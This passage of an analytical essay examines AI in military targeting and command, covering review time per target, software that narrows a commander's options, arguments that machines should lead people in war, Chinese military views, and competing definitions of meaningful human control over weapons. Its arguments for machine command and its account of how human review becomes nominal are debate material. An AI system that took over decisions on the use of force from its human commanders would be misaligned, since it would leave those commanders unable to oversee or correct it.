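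The official position is that people stayed in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop noted that he did not name a particular system. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that it is unclear exactly how the military has used Maven in the war.

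A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer for each one because many officers can work at once and planners may have chosen some of the targets long before the war. The time available for each target depends partly on the number of reviewers. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a team of 20 had to review 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, each target would get less than ten minutes of one person's time. Central Command has not said how many people reviewed its targets or how many recommendations they rejected.

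On the first day of the campaign, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare cites a New York Times report, based on accounts from US officials, that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Defense One (2026) inferred from the strike that Maven moves targeting along faster than people can validate it. None of these accounts shows that AI selected the school or that a hurried reviewer missed it, and an outdated entry in a database compiled by people could have led to the same strike.

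### Three hundred options

Even a conscientious reviewer runs out of time when software proposes many options. Suppose a commander must stop an armoured column from reaching a town, and a program offers 300 courses of action. At 20 seconds each, she would need 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes, to look at them all once, without comparing any two. In the Air Force's DASH 2 trial, software produced options far faster than that. She has five minutes, which is enough for 15. The program therefore has to shorten the list, and it might do so in stages:

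| What the program does | Options left | Time to review | What the program relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists everything | 300 | 100 minutes | – |
| Removes plans that cannot work | 150 | 50 minutes | Facts about fuel, range and weather |
| Removes plans that break the rules of engagement | 120 | 40 minutes | Facts, and limits that people have set |
| Shows the 15 that delay the column longest | 15 | 5 minutes | A view that delay matters most |

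The early stages take little of the decision away from the commander, because she would never choose a plan that needs more fuel than the aircraft can carry, and people wrote the rules of engagement. The last stage can take away more. Suppose all 15 plans destroy a bridge that refugees are crossing, because that delays the column longest. The fortieth plan would block the road beyond the river instead, delaying the column an hour less and killing nobody. The commander would have preferred that plan. She is free to choose any of the 15, but sorting the plans by delay has already put an extra hour ahead of the refugees' lives.

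This can happen even if she has no automation bias. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) calls it the triage trap. The system narrows her choices "long before a commander is aware a choice has been made", whereas in ordinary automation bias she sees the alternatives and discounts them.

Sorting can still help people lead. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which people hand technical details to AI and spend more time on higher-level choices, such as whether an attack would be lawful. For that to work here, the commander has to choose how the program sorts. She could require every shortlist to include the best plan that is expected to kill no civilians, which would have shown her the road-block.

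She could also check a few of the plans hidden from her. Suppose she would prefer 30 of the 285 hidden plans to anything on the shortlist. Looking at three hidden plans at random takes a minute and has a 28 per cent chance of turning up at least one of the 30. If she did this in ten similar decisions, the chance of finding at least one preferable plan would be about 96 per cent. The check would often find the problem too late to help the first column, but her staff would soon learn that the program was sorting by the wrong standard.

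### Giving the reviewer a real decision

A minimum review time is the simplest safeguard. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested something similar, using decisions about healthier meals. Some people had to wait for the AI's suggestion, ask to see it, or give their own answer first. These measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did, although people liked them less. The British findings on the Tornado suggest that a pause can also help when new information is still coming in. But a reviewer who has to wait may still not look at the evidence. A crew facing a real missile cannot wait, which is why writers such as Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras treat human review as a bottleneck.

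For planned strikes, the time available to review each name depends mostly on staffing. Reviewing 37,000 names for ten minutes each would take about 6,170 hours, or a month's work for 39 officers. That would be a small commitment for a large army, so if officers spend 20 seconds on each name, somebody has probably decided that a longer review is not worth the effort.

An army could instead limit the number of recommendations. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder from their clinic's software with each additional one it showed during a patient's visit. Those clinicians responded to the overload by ignoring reminders, but a targeting officer under pressure to produce strikes might approve every recommendation.

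Shereshevsky gives another reason for a limit. In his illustration, people find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. He argues that armies have often spared lawful targets partly because they could not attack them all, so faster software could greatly increase the destruction even if every approval were correct. He and Yuval Shany consider, among other remedies, allowing software-assisted strikes only on high-value targets, though he admits that these would be hard to define. People would also have to choose which targets to include within the limit, or the machine's ranking would determine that too.

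Neither measure shows whether reviewers catch mistakes. Airports test this by inserting images of guns and knives into X-ray scans of real luggage and counting how many the screeners notice. An army could plant false recommendations in the same way, as long as it ensured that no weapon could act on them. Suppose an officer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60 per cent. If she also caught 12 real errors in that time, there were probably about 20, and she missed about eight. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

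Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer may therefore get worse at catching errors as the machine makes fewer of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which similarly found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

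Reviewers also need evidence of their own. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. Access to the original data is not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans alongside a supposed AI assessment. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when that assessment was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

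A targeting officer would be better protected from the program's mistakes if she recorded her own assessment before seeing the program's, and if some of her evidence came from a source the program had not used. If she and the program rely on the same blurred drone footage, both may mistake a water tanker for a missile launcher. A patrol that has driven past the tanker is unlikely to make that mistake.

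Independent checking requires skills that people may lose if software does most of the work. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found a growth 28 per cent of the time before the clinics adopted it and 22 per cent afterwards, although other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the fall. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures without the computer's help, tasks that more closely resemble a targeting officer's work.

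Dobos and colleagues discuss the related worry that soldiers who leave moral decisions to machines will become worse at making them, though their experiment did not test this. The obvious precaution is regular practice without the system, such as building target files from raw intelligence and deciding which to reject. The studies of doctors and pilots show why such practice might be needed, but they did not test how much would be enough.

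## Should the machine lead where it is faster or more skilled?

More time, more reviewers and regular practice make human control more meaningful, but they also slow a force down, and an enemy that lets machines decide may act first. Some writers conclude that in parts of war the machine should lead and people should carry out its instructions. They argue against the "centaur" model of human leadership, which the Pentagon adopted in 2015.

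### Scharre's centaur

In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Paul Scharre (2015) used the chess term "centaur" for teams in which people lead and machines supply speed and precision. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He argued that machine intelligence is "brittle", meaning that it can beat people at a narrow task but fails badly in situations its programmers did not foresee, whereas people adapt.

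Scharre therefore expected people to command "at the mission level" and leave many individual tasks to machines. An officer might tell a group of drones to search a valley for missile launchers, let them divide up the search, and step in when one finds a launcher beside a clinic. That November, according to Scharre's *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work described such teams as a core part of Pentagon strategy.

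The model has lost some of its original support. Scharre used chess as an example, but people have since stopped adding much to the best chess programs. He also wrote that machines would have significant limitations "barring major advances" in methods such as neural networks, and those advances have since happened.

### The minotaur

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) reverse the centaur image. They use the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, to describe teams in which AI makes the decisions and people do the physical work. Their argument starts from the history of AI, where researchers expected chess and calculation to be hard for machines but found it much harder to build a robot that could climb stairs or pick up a cup. If machines are better at planning than at carrying a crate through mud, an army that combines people and machines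 will often do best by having the machines plan and the people do the carrying.

Machines already direct people in Amazon's warehouses, where a handheld device directs each worker to the next item and its location. The software assigns goods to the places where they can be collected fastest, so workers could not find them without it. Long-haul truckers increasingly follow routes assigned by an algorithm, while sensors report their speed and sometimes trigger automatic penalties.

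Sparrow and Henschke think drones have misled people about how human-machine teams will work in war, because the sky contains few obstacles. On land, soldiers still have to tow a gun into position and load it, but software can choose the target and even fire the gun. At sea, software can plot a ship's route and rank threats while sailors repair the engines.

A machine can come to lead without anyone formally putting it in charge. An infantry headset might begin by marking possible threats. Once it combines data from a dozen sensors, including information a soldier can't see for himself, he may endanger his friends by ignoring it. Sparrow and Henschke expect that such advice will eventually have the force of an order.

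They also offer a moral argument for the minotaur. Commanders owe it to their soldiers not to expose them to unnecessary risk, so if fewer soldiers would die under a machine's plans, a commander may have a duty to use those plans. Suppose ten soldiers die per operation under her own plans and seven under the software's. Over 100 operations, 300 more soldiers would die if she used her own plans.

That calculation assumes the number of operations stays the same. If lower losses led the government to order 150 operations, 1,050 soldiers would die instead of 1,000. Scharre warned in 2015 that new technology can create a seductive illusion of quick, easy wars.

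The comparison with warehouses is also weaker than it looks. Amazon knows what it wants, records every parcel, and has no opponent trying to confuse its software. An army's enemy would try to do that, and could also jam the link between the software and the soldiers. The risk of jamming favours having a sergeant who can lead when the headset goes blank, although it is also a common argument for letting drones act alone.

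Better robots would not put people back in charge, however. If machines learned to load guns as well as they choose targets, an army could remove the people from the minotaur, leaving an autonomous weapon.

### Sending people to their deaths

Sparrow and Henschke are uneasy about the future they predict, in which an AI general might use soldiers as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more valuable robot. They argue that if the worry is that machines would waste lives, evidence of lower casualties should eventually resolve it. That evidence would not resolve the objection that a machine should not risk human lives at all.

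Sparrow and Henschke offer two grounds for that objection. Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a tool, and it is hard to see how a machine could show a soldier the respect this requires. Republican political thought holds that people are unfree when they live under someone's arbitrary power, and a machine's power may always be arbitrary because it cannot really give or answer reasons. In a podcast about the article, both accept that software can produce what looks like a reason for an order, but Sparrow says that it has no "skin in the game".

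Sparrow and Henschke then weaken both objections themselves. Human generals also use soldiers for larger purposes, often without explaining why, and soldiers arguably consent to this when they enlist. Even so, they feel that something is wrong with giving a machine the authority to send people to their deaths, because it seems to rank machines above people. They don't resolve the conflict between this concern and the lives that machine leadership might save. But they argue that anyone who thinks a machine should not order soldiers into danger will find it hard to explain why a machine may choose which enemies to kill.

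Scharre conceded a good deal when he debated Sparrow that June in a podcast, the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023). He said that AI players of computer strategy games control the same units as their human opponents, so their advantage lies in processing information and making decisions. The centaur model gives those functions to people. He added that Kasparov himself now described chess as moving to a "shepherd" model, in which a person chooses the right program for each job and leaves it to work.

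Scharre was willing to give machines the tasks where only accuracy and reliability matter, once machines do them better than people. But he thought there might be other tasks that only people should do, "not because the machines cannot do them but because they should not". He suggested decisions about the use of force, which he called the essence of the military profession. His defence of human leadership had shifted from the performance claim towards the authority claim, so evidence that machines command better would no longer refute it.

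He also argued that armies have a choice. China and the United States use facial recognition very differently, and he estimated that the Pentagon, despite its talk about AI, was spending only about 1 per cent of its budget on it. Sparrow replied that moral concerns would be hard to defend if a rival adopted AI command and it worked. An army that followed might be unable to return to human command, because its generals would lose the skill once they stopped commanding in real wars.

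Yet the enthusiasts for autonomy who told Sparrow that AI would outperform humans became cagey when he asked whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew.

### The argument from speed

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, make a case for machine decisions that could hold even if people had better judgment. The title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy has to wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt. She falls behind and stuffs them into her hat. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

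Hill and Gerras accept, for the sake of argument, that people and machines have different strengths. But they argue that combining the two will not always produce a better team, because the pace of the work can prevent people from using their strengths.

First, more decisions are needed because more sensors find more targets, more uncrewed weapons become available to attack them, and networks make each attack depend on others.

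Second, a bottleneck forms. Suppose software sends an officer 40 targets an hour and she needs two minutes to check each one. Working without a break, she can check 30, so the backlog grows by ten every hour. If she takes them in order, a new target will wait 20 minutes after the first hour and two hours after the sixth. An enemy gun that moves every 20 minutes will be gone before she reaches it.

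Third, she improvises. Colleagues could help, but they may be just as busy, and military culture discourages giving up. Hill and Gerras describe three shortcuts:

- She may bundle decisions, approving an attack on all the artillery in a sector and letting the software pick the guns. She is then in the loop on paper but only on the loop in practice.
- She may defer to the machine and approve whatever it recommends.
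- She may change its settings without permission, so that it shows her less information or asks for her consent less often.

Each shortcut clears her queue but can cause other problems. If she gives herself longer to respond, for example, a battery waiting for her approval might fire after friendly infantry have moved into the area. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to kill without human intervention are "probably inevitable", though they don't welcome this. They add that a machine designed to be sensitive to human risk might choose more compassionately than an officer using software built only to support her decisions. A later War Room podcast with them has the slogan "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose".

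The steps are plausible, but Hill and Gerras do not test them in an experiment. Their wartime example is Lavender, where the long queue came from the Israeli military's own list of targets. The officer could also do better than work through her queue in order. If she always took the newest target and dropped the rest, she would check 30 out of every 40 in time. An attacker can often accept missing the other ten, since a gun that escapes today may turn up tomorrow, but a ship's crew can't let every fourth missile through.

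The shortcuts are dangerous largely because officers take them without permission. Her commander could openly authorise strikes on any artillery in the sector for the next hour, except within 500 metres of the village. The software would then choose which guns to strike, within limits that a person had considered. Hill and Gerras's argument is a strong reason not to claim that a person approves each strike when she has no time to do so, but it doesn't show that people must give up setting the objective.

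Speed also creates a problem for machine leadership. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a legal minimum of human involvement. Its central argument is that autonomy is most useful when decisions are fast and communications fail, which is also when it is most dangerous, because AI is then most fragile and nobody can catch its mistakes.

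### Command in Chinese military writing

The fear that a rival will hand command to machines first makes both arguments more persuasive. American planners worry most about China, whose military writers disagree about how to divide command between humans and machines.

A translated Chinese text hosted by Erickson (2024) predicts that future weapon systems will "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". Another translated passage from Erickson argues that uncrewed systems able to decide for themselves can avoid the delays of command from the rear and strike before a target escapes.

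Others describe a partnership. CNA (2021), an American research organisation, surveyed 52 articles from Chinese party, government and military media and found that writers saw future war as combining human and machine intelligence, though most did not explicitly define this combination. Iida (2022), in *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, reports that writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with AI commanding alongside human officers and each making up for the other's weaknesses.

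The Chinese military's official position is that people should lead. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), an article in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, argued on New Year's Eve 2024 that AI lacks self-awareness and must remain a tool guided by human judgment. The article said people should plan, AI should execute, and commanders should make the final decisions. This arrangement is close to Scharre's centaur. Another PLA Daily article, which Liu describes in the South China Morning Post, warned that AI systems that tell commanders what they want to hear could worsen their decisions.

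These articles show what the PLA is willing to say in public, which may differ from what it builds. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, another article in the paper, notes that editors review the paper's contents for alignment with military and party positions. War on the Rocks counted 45 PLA Daily articles in 2018 that discussed AI and explicitly asserted the human commander's final authority, and 153 in 2025. But articles mentioning AI or uncrewed systems also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so articles asserting human authority increased only somewhat faster than coverage of the technology.

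Procurement is a better guide to what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of the PLA's public requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024 and found that it was pursuing AI for command, intelligence and targeting. These requests show that the PLA wants software to influence decisions, but not whether officers will be able to overrule the software.

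China's leaders also have a political reason to keep humans in command. RAND (2026) finds that some PLA researchers want lower-level officers to make more decisions, because new technology and large amounts of data will increase the demands on commanders. Beijing prefers centralised command, which protects its political control of the military. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* reports that Chinese theorists expect collaboration with machines to improve centralised decision-making, so AI could serve that preference too. A leadership that distrusts its officers might even prefer software it can program, as long as it believes the software will carry out its orders.

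### Which decisions are urgent?

The case for speed is strongest when the enemy sets a deadline that people cannot meet. Few military decisions are like that, as some rough examples show:

| Decision | Time available | Likely cost of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at a missile heading for a ship | Seconds | The ship |
| Firing at a gun that is about to move | Minutes | One chance to destroy the gun |
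| Sending a brigade to another sector | Hours | Often small |
| Striking a fixed target, such as a bridge | Days | Often none |
| Starting an offensive or accepting a truce | Days to months | Depends on what the enemy does meanwhile |

Physical movement often takes so long that faster thinking makes little difference. If a brigade needs six hours to reach its new sector, cutting the planning time from 20 minutes to one shortens the whole operation by 5 per cent. A commander who spends those 19 minutes asking whether the brigade should move at all has probably used them well. But if the target is a gun that is about to move, a 19-minute delay would make the strike miss.

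The answer also depends on the domain. In the podcast with Scharre, Sparrow expected machines to do all the fighting in space and probably to make the combat decisions under the sea, but he found it hard to imagine robots taking over infantry combat any time soon.

Taking longer sometimes leads to a better decision. When President John F. Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, many of his advisers favoured air strikes. A planning program could have produced an excellent air campaign that afternoon. Kennedy took six days before announcing a naval blockade instead. Americans learned decades later that Soviet forces on the island already had tactical nuclear weapons at the time. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf of the Army War College draw on wargames to warn of the danger that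 machines will rush people into decisions that are "tactically efficient yet strategically disastrous".

### Directing the fight and choosing its purpose

A machine can direct people without choosing what their work is for. Amazon's software sends a worker to fetch a kettle, but it did not decide to sell kettles or promise next-day delivery. Sparrow and Henschke accept that the same could hold in war. A squad that takes orders from an AI is a minotaur, but the larger team is a centaur if a human officer commands the AI. Sparrow and Henschke presume that civilian leaders would set an AI's war objectives even if it became the nation's top general. Their prediction is compatible with much of what Ryseff wants.

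Suppose a commander orders a company to hold a mountain pass until 6 p.m. so that a refugee convoy can get through. Software decides where each platoon goes, when it moves and what it fires at, so every soldier in the pass is taking orders from a machine. The commander is still the dominant partner, because she sets the purpose, forbids fire on the monastery above the road, and can stop the operation.

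A commander may not need to understand every order a machine gives her. Hill and Blair (2025) recall in *Alien Oracles* that when General Ulysses S. Grant planned to march on Vicksburg without his supply lines in 1863, his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman predicted defeat, but Grant took the city. A commander who rejects every machine plan that looks wrong to her would also reject the occasional one that, like Grant's, would have worked. But Sherman could judge Grant by his earlier campaigns and knew that he wanted the same victory. To trust software in this way, she would need a record of tests in similar conditions and good reason to think that it was pursuing her objective.

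Purpose and execution are no longer separate if the commander's order leaves an important trade-off open. Say the software finds two ways to hold the pass. One has a 95 per cent chance of success and would kill about 12 of her soldiers, while the other has a 90 per cent chance and would kill about four. If the software picks the first, it treats five percentage points as worth at least eight lives, which the commander never told it to do. She could specify beforehand how many lives a higher chance of success is worth, or require the software to show her both plans, which she has time to look at here. If she does neither, the software decides part of what the pass is worth, although it appears only to be assigning platoons.

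The difference between setting an objective and carrying it out is less clear to soldiers lower in the chain of command. Suppose a general orders a platoon to hold a pass in order to save refugees. The general sees holding the pass as execution, but for the platoon it is the whole objective. A machine that assigns tasks therefore always sets objectives for the people below it. Whether people remain dominant depends on whether someone above the machine has decided what those tasks are for and what losses are acceptable.

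### When the purpose changes during the fight

Suppose a team is ordered to hold a pass for a convoy, but a landslide blocks the road and the convoy turns back. Software given only the order will keep holding the pass. If it was also told about the convoy and receives the news that it has turned back, it can recommend a withdrawal, as a lieutenant who knew the commander's intent would.

Suppose the convoy is still coming, and the enemy offers to let it through if the company surrenders the pass. Accepting would save the refugees and probably the soldiers, but it would open the road to the next town. The original order doesn't settle whether that is a good bargain. The software can estimate how likely the enemy is to keep its word, but somebody has to decide how much protecting the town matters now.

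The commander could tell the software to refer any such offer to her, but she cannot list every event that might change her purpose. The software also needs instructions for the minutes before she answers, when ceasing fire may lose the pass and continuing may ruin the chance of a deal. This problem hardly matters where the purpose is stable, as in defending a ship from missiles. It matters most in fast fighting among civilians, where people have strong reason to reconsider their purpose but little time to do so.

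Whole wars change purpose in this way. The United States entered the Korean War in 1950 to repel North Korea's invasion of the South. After the landing at Inchon succeeded that September, Washington allowed General Douglas MacArthur to cross into the North and destroy its army, provided that no major Chinese or Soviet forces had entered, and the aim soon expanded to uniting Korea. Chinese troops drove his forces back that winter, and by 1951 Washington was ready to settle near the old border. Because the objective changed with the course of the war, no instruction written at the start could have served throughout.

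Human commanders can also fail to stop in time. MacArthur kept advancing after his troops had captured Chinese soldiers, because he and Washington underestimated how many had entered Korea. A machine with better intelligence might have warned them sooner. That would have improved how the war was fought and given the president an earlier chance to reconsider its purpose.

Sparrow is firmest about the decision to start a war, which he says nobody should base on a machine's choice. He acknowledges that the argument from speed also supports letting machines make this decision, because a government that fears a first strike may feel it has to strike within minutes. But governments can address that fear without deciding faster. Nuclear powers hide missile submarines at sea so that an enemy cannot destroy all their weapons at once, which lets a president who doubts a warning wait to find out whether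 it is true.

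## What makes human control meaningful?

A commander can leave the fighting to software and still be in charge, but people disagree about how much she must do and know to have real control. They have debated this since 2013 using the term "meaningful human control", a contested standard that requires human involvement in the use of force to be substantial and not merely formal.

### How the phrase began

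In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later, *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, compared that promise with the Ministry of Defence's own doctrine. It quotes a passage about a drone that searches an area and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. According to the ministry, letting the drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the software applied the laws of war properly. A minister could still say that such a drone was under human control, because somebody would have launched it and told it what to look for.

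Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to rule this out and listed three requirements. The operator and the planners need enough information about the target area, the reason for choosing each target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the results.

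These requirements apply to "individual attacks". One attack may include several targets, but the group argued that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings. It also said that setting a mission's parameters beforehand was "clearly not sufficient". Much of the later disagreement is about this last claim.

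### What people have taken it to mean

Suppose a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) use this example in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* to show that a person can fire every shot and still lack meaningful control, because they know nothing about the targets. In their account, meaningful control requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and the operators trained, to ensure that the operators can control it effectively.

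The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaign group of experts, had proposed a stricter standard in 2014. It wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate about the target, and the means to react to any change and quickly abort the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that soldiers have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone after throwing it. A definition that excludes most weapons in history does not help identify what is new about autonomous ones.

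In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written for diplomats in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) argue that people have more control over a technology when it is predictable, reliable and transparent. Users also need accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the context, and someone must be accountable. People must act while their information is still relevant, and timely intervention must be possible. However, the intervention can come from another system or a process as well as from a person, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. Roff and Moyes add that if the user's goal changes, the system has to adopt the new goal, and the user has to be able to confirm that it has.

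Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from a theory of free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person controls an action when it comes from a mechanism that is her own and that responds to reasons. A driver who would brake if a child ran into the road controls her car in this sense, even on a trip when no child appears. A driver who is having a seizure does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines with two conditions:

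- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and understands her own responsibility for it.

A landmine fails the tracking condition because it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, even if the person who laid it wanted to stop only soldiers. It can still satisfy the tracing condition if that person knew exactly what it might do. Tracing is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, cases where a machine causes a wrong and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible for it.

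The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate focuses too much on the operator and the weapon, because armed forces spread control over the whole targeting process. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a pilot who bombs a fixed target that he may not have chosen and may find only through his sensors. Lawyers, staff officers and commanders have already made most of the decisions. Anyone who looked only at the cockpit would conclude that the pilot had little control, although the force as a whole may have had a great deal.

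Spreading control creates a risk that each person will assume someone else has checked. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* warns that when decisions are made in many locations and through networked systems, the difficulties are more fundamental than straightforward problems to fix.

### A gun that shoots down rockets

The C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) is a radar-guided gun that the US Army adapted from the Phalanx gun on warships to protect bases. It is a useful test case because few people object to it and no one could aim it by hand in time. Scharre reports in *Centaur Warfighting* (2016) that American operators give final approval for each target, after checking that it is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. But Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with automatic defences that keep a person only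 on the loop. A base that ran its C-RAM that way would be a harder test of human control.

The base is in a desert, and the authorities have closed the sky above it to aircraft for the night. The radar detects a rocket 15 seconds before it would land, and the gun opens fire 11 seconds later. People make most of the choices before then:

| Choice | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: protect the people on the base | Base commander | Weeks before |
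| Target type: small, fast objects falling towards the base | Engineers write the criteria and an air defence officer approves them | Years to days before |
| Area and duration: one sector of sky, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Air defence officer | Before the shift |
| Stopping rule: cease fire if an aircraft enters the sector | Base commander | Before the shift |
| Which object to fire at, and when | Software | Within seconds |
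| Whether to stop the gun | Operator | Within 11 seconds, to prevent the first shot |

Now suppose that an airliner strays into the sector during a rocket attack, and that the software has no way to recognise it. The operator may see it in time and stop the gun, or may miss it. The accounts give different answers:

| Account | Sky is empty | Airliner enters, operator can stop the gun in time | Airliner enters, nobody notices |
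|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably satisfied | Satisfied if she considers the new situation | Not satisfied |
| ICRAC | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Satisfied | Satisfied | Doubtful |
| Roff and Moyes | Satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Tracking | Satisfied | Satisfied by gun and operator together | Not satisfied |
| Tracing | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

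The arrangement fails ICRAC's standard even when no aircraft are nearby, because nobody has time to deliberate about each rocket. The standard seems too strict, since a rocket carries no people and everyone on the base wants it stopped, which leaves almost nothing to deliberate about.

The result of Article 36's test depends on what counts as one attack. If every burst of fire is a separate attack, no person starts any of them, and the test would rule out a weapon that few people oppose. But the group judged by whether a situation needs fresh consideration, which the tenth rocket in an empty sky hardly does, though a rocket with an airliner behind it would.

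In the airliner case, tracing can succeed even though tracking fails. An investigation could establish that the air defence officer understood the gun, knew that aircraft sometimes stray, and accepted responsibility for the shift. The victims' families could then hold the officer to account, but this would not have protected the passengers. An army therefore cannot show that it controlled a weapon merely by naming the person responsible.

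Engineers could connect the gun to the airliner's transponder, which broadcasts its identity and position, so that the gun holds fire by itself. Roff and Moyes's account would then allow an automatic intervention even if the operator had noticed nothing. Engineers could instead make the gun wait for her approval before firing at each rocket, but the change would mainly mean that a lapse in her attention endangers the base, rather than the airliner as it does when the gun fires unless she stops it.

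The stopping rule also contains a judgment about what lives are worth. Suppose each rocket that lands kills two people on average, and the gun has a 0.7 chance of stopping it. Firing then saves 1.4 lives on average. With 140 people on the airliner, firing kills more people than it saves, on average, if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of bringing the airliner down. The commander's rule is to hold fire even if that chance is one in a thousand. She may have good reasons, because the passengers have no part in the war and an operator can apply a simple rule in seconds. But it is her judgment, and she makes it before she knows how great the risk will be.

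### Are limits set beforehand enough?

The C-RAM's operator can at least watch and intervene. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, considers a harder case, weapons that nobody can guide or stop once they are under way. Wood argues that people can keep meaningful control over such weapons through limits set before launch, but does not claim that armies should use them.

Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, points out that soldiers cannot supervise a buried anti-tank mine or call back an artillery shell, but few people consider either weapon inherently out of control. He argues that requiring direct control over individual attacks would mean banning these weapons and many missile defences. Following Sean Welsh, he distinguishes a "policy loop", in which people write the rules for a weapon, from a "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. In his view,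 only the policy loop needs to include people.

People can tighten those rules in several ways. They can restrict the hardware, since a weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away. They can also restrict where and when it operates, what it looks for, and how certain it must be before it fires. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon whose radar, sound and ground-vibration sensors can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or launches it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. If it destroys a bulldozer anyway, Wood would say that she was in control and took a known risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from.

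He calls such a weapon "will-extending", because it carries out a decision that a person has already made. He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, chiefly decision-support software whose users defer to its recommendations. An officer who takes 20 seconds to approve a name is in the loop, but she may decide less than a colleague who launches an irretrievable weapon into a valley he has studied for a week. The evidence on weak human review makes this contrast plausible.

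Wood applies Goldfarb and Lindsay's idea of judgment in advance to the use of force. The argument counts against the view that control always requires someone to supervise at the moment of attack, but the commander still gives up the power to overrule.

Wood also rejects the tracking condition. He imagines wearing a thick sweater in his office, which leads his smart thermostat to cool the room while a colleague who may fall ill in the cold is visiting. The thermostat does not respond to the colleague's health, but Wood says he still controls it and has failed in his duty to his colleague. Similarly, he says someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over her weapon and is using it with gross negligence.

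The disagreement is partly about what "control" means. Wood uses it to mean a person's command of a tool, while tracking concerns whether the results keep matching the reasons that matter. A government that wants to protect airliners needs both. The example of blind firing is also hard to reconcile with his own requirement that a user be able to reasonably foresee what the weapon will do.

### When the situation or the machine surprises people

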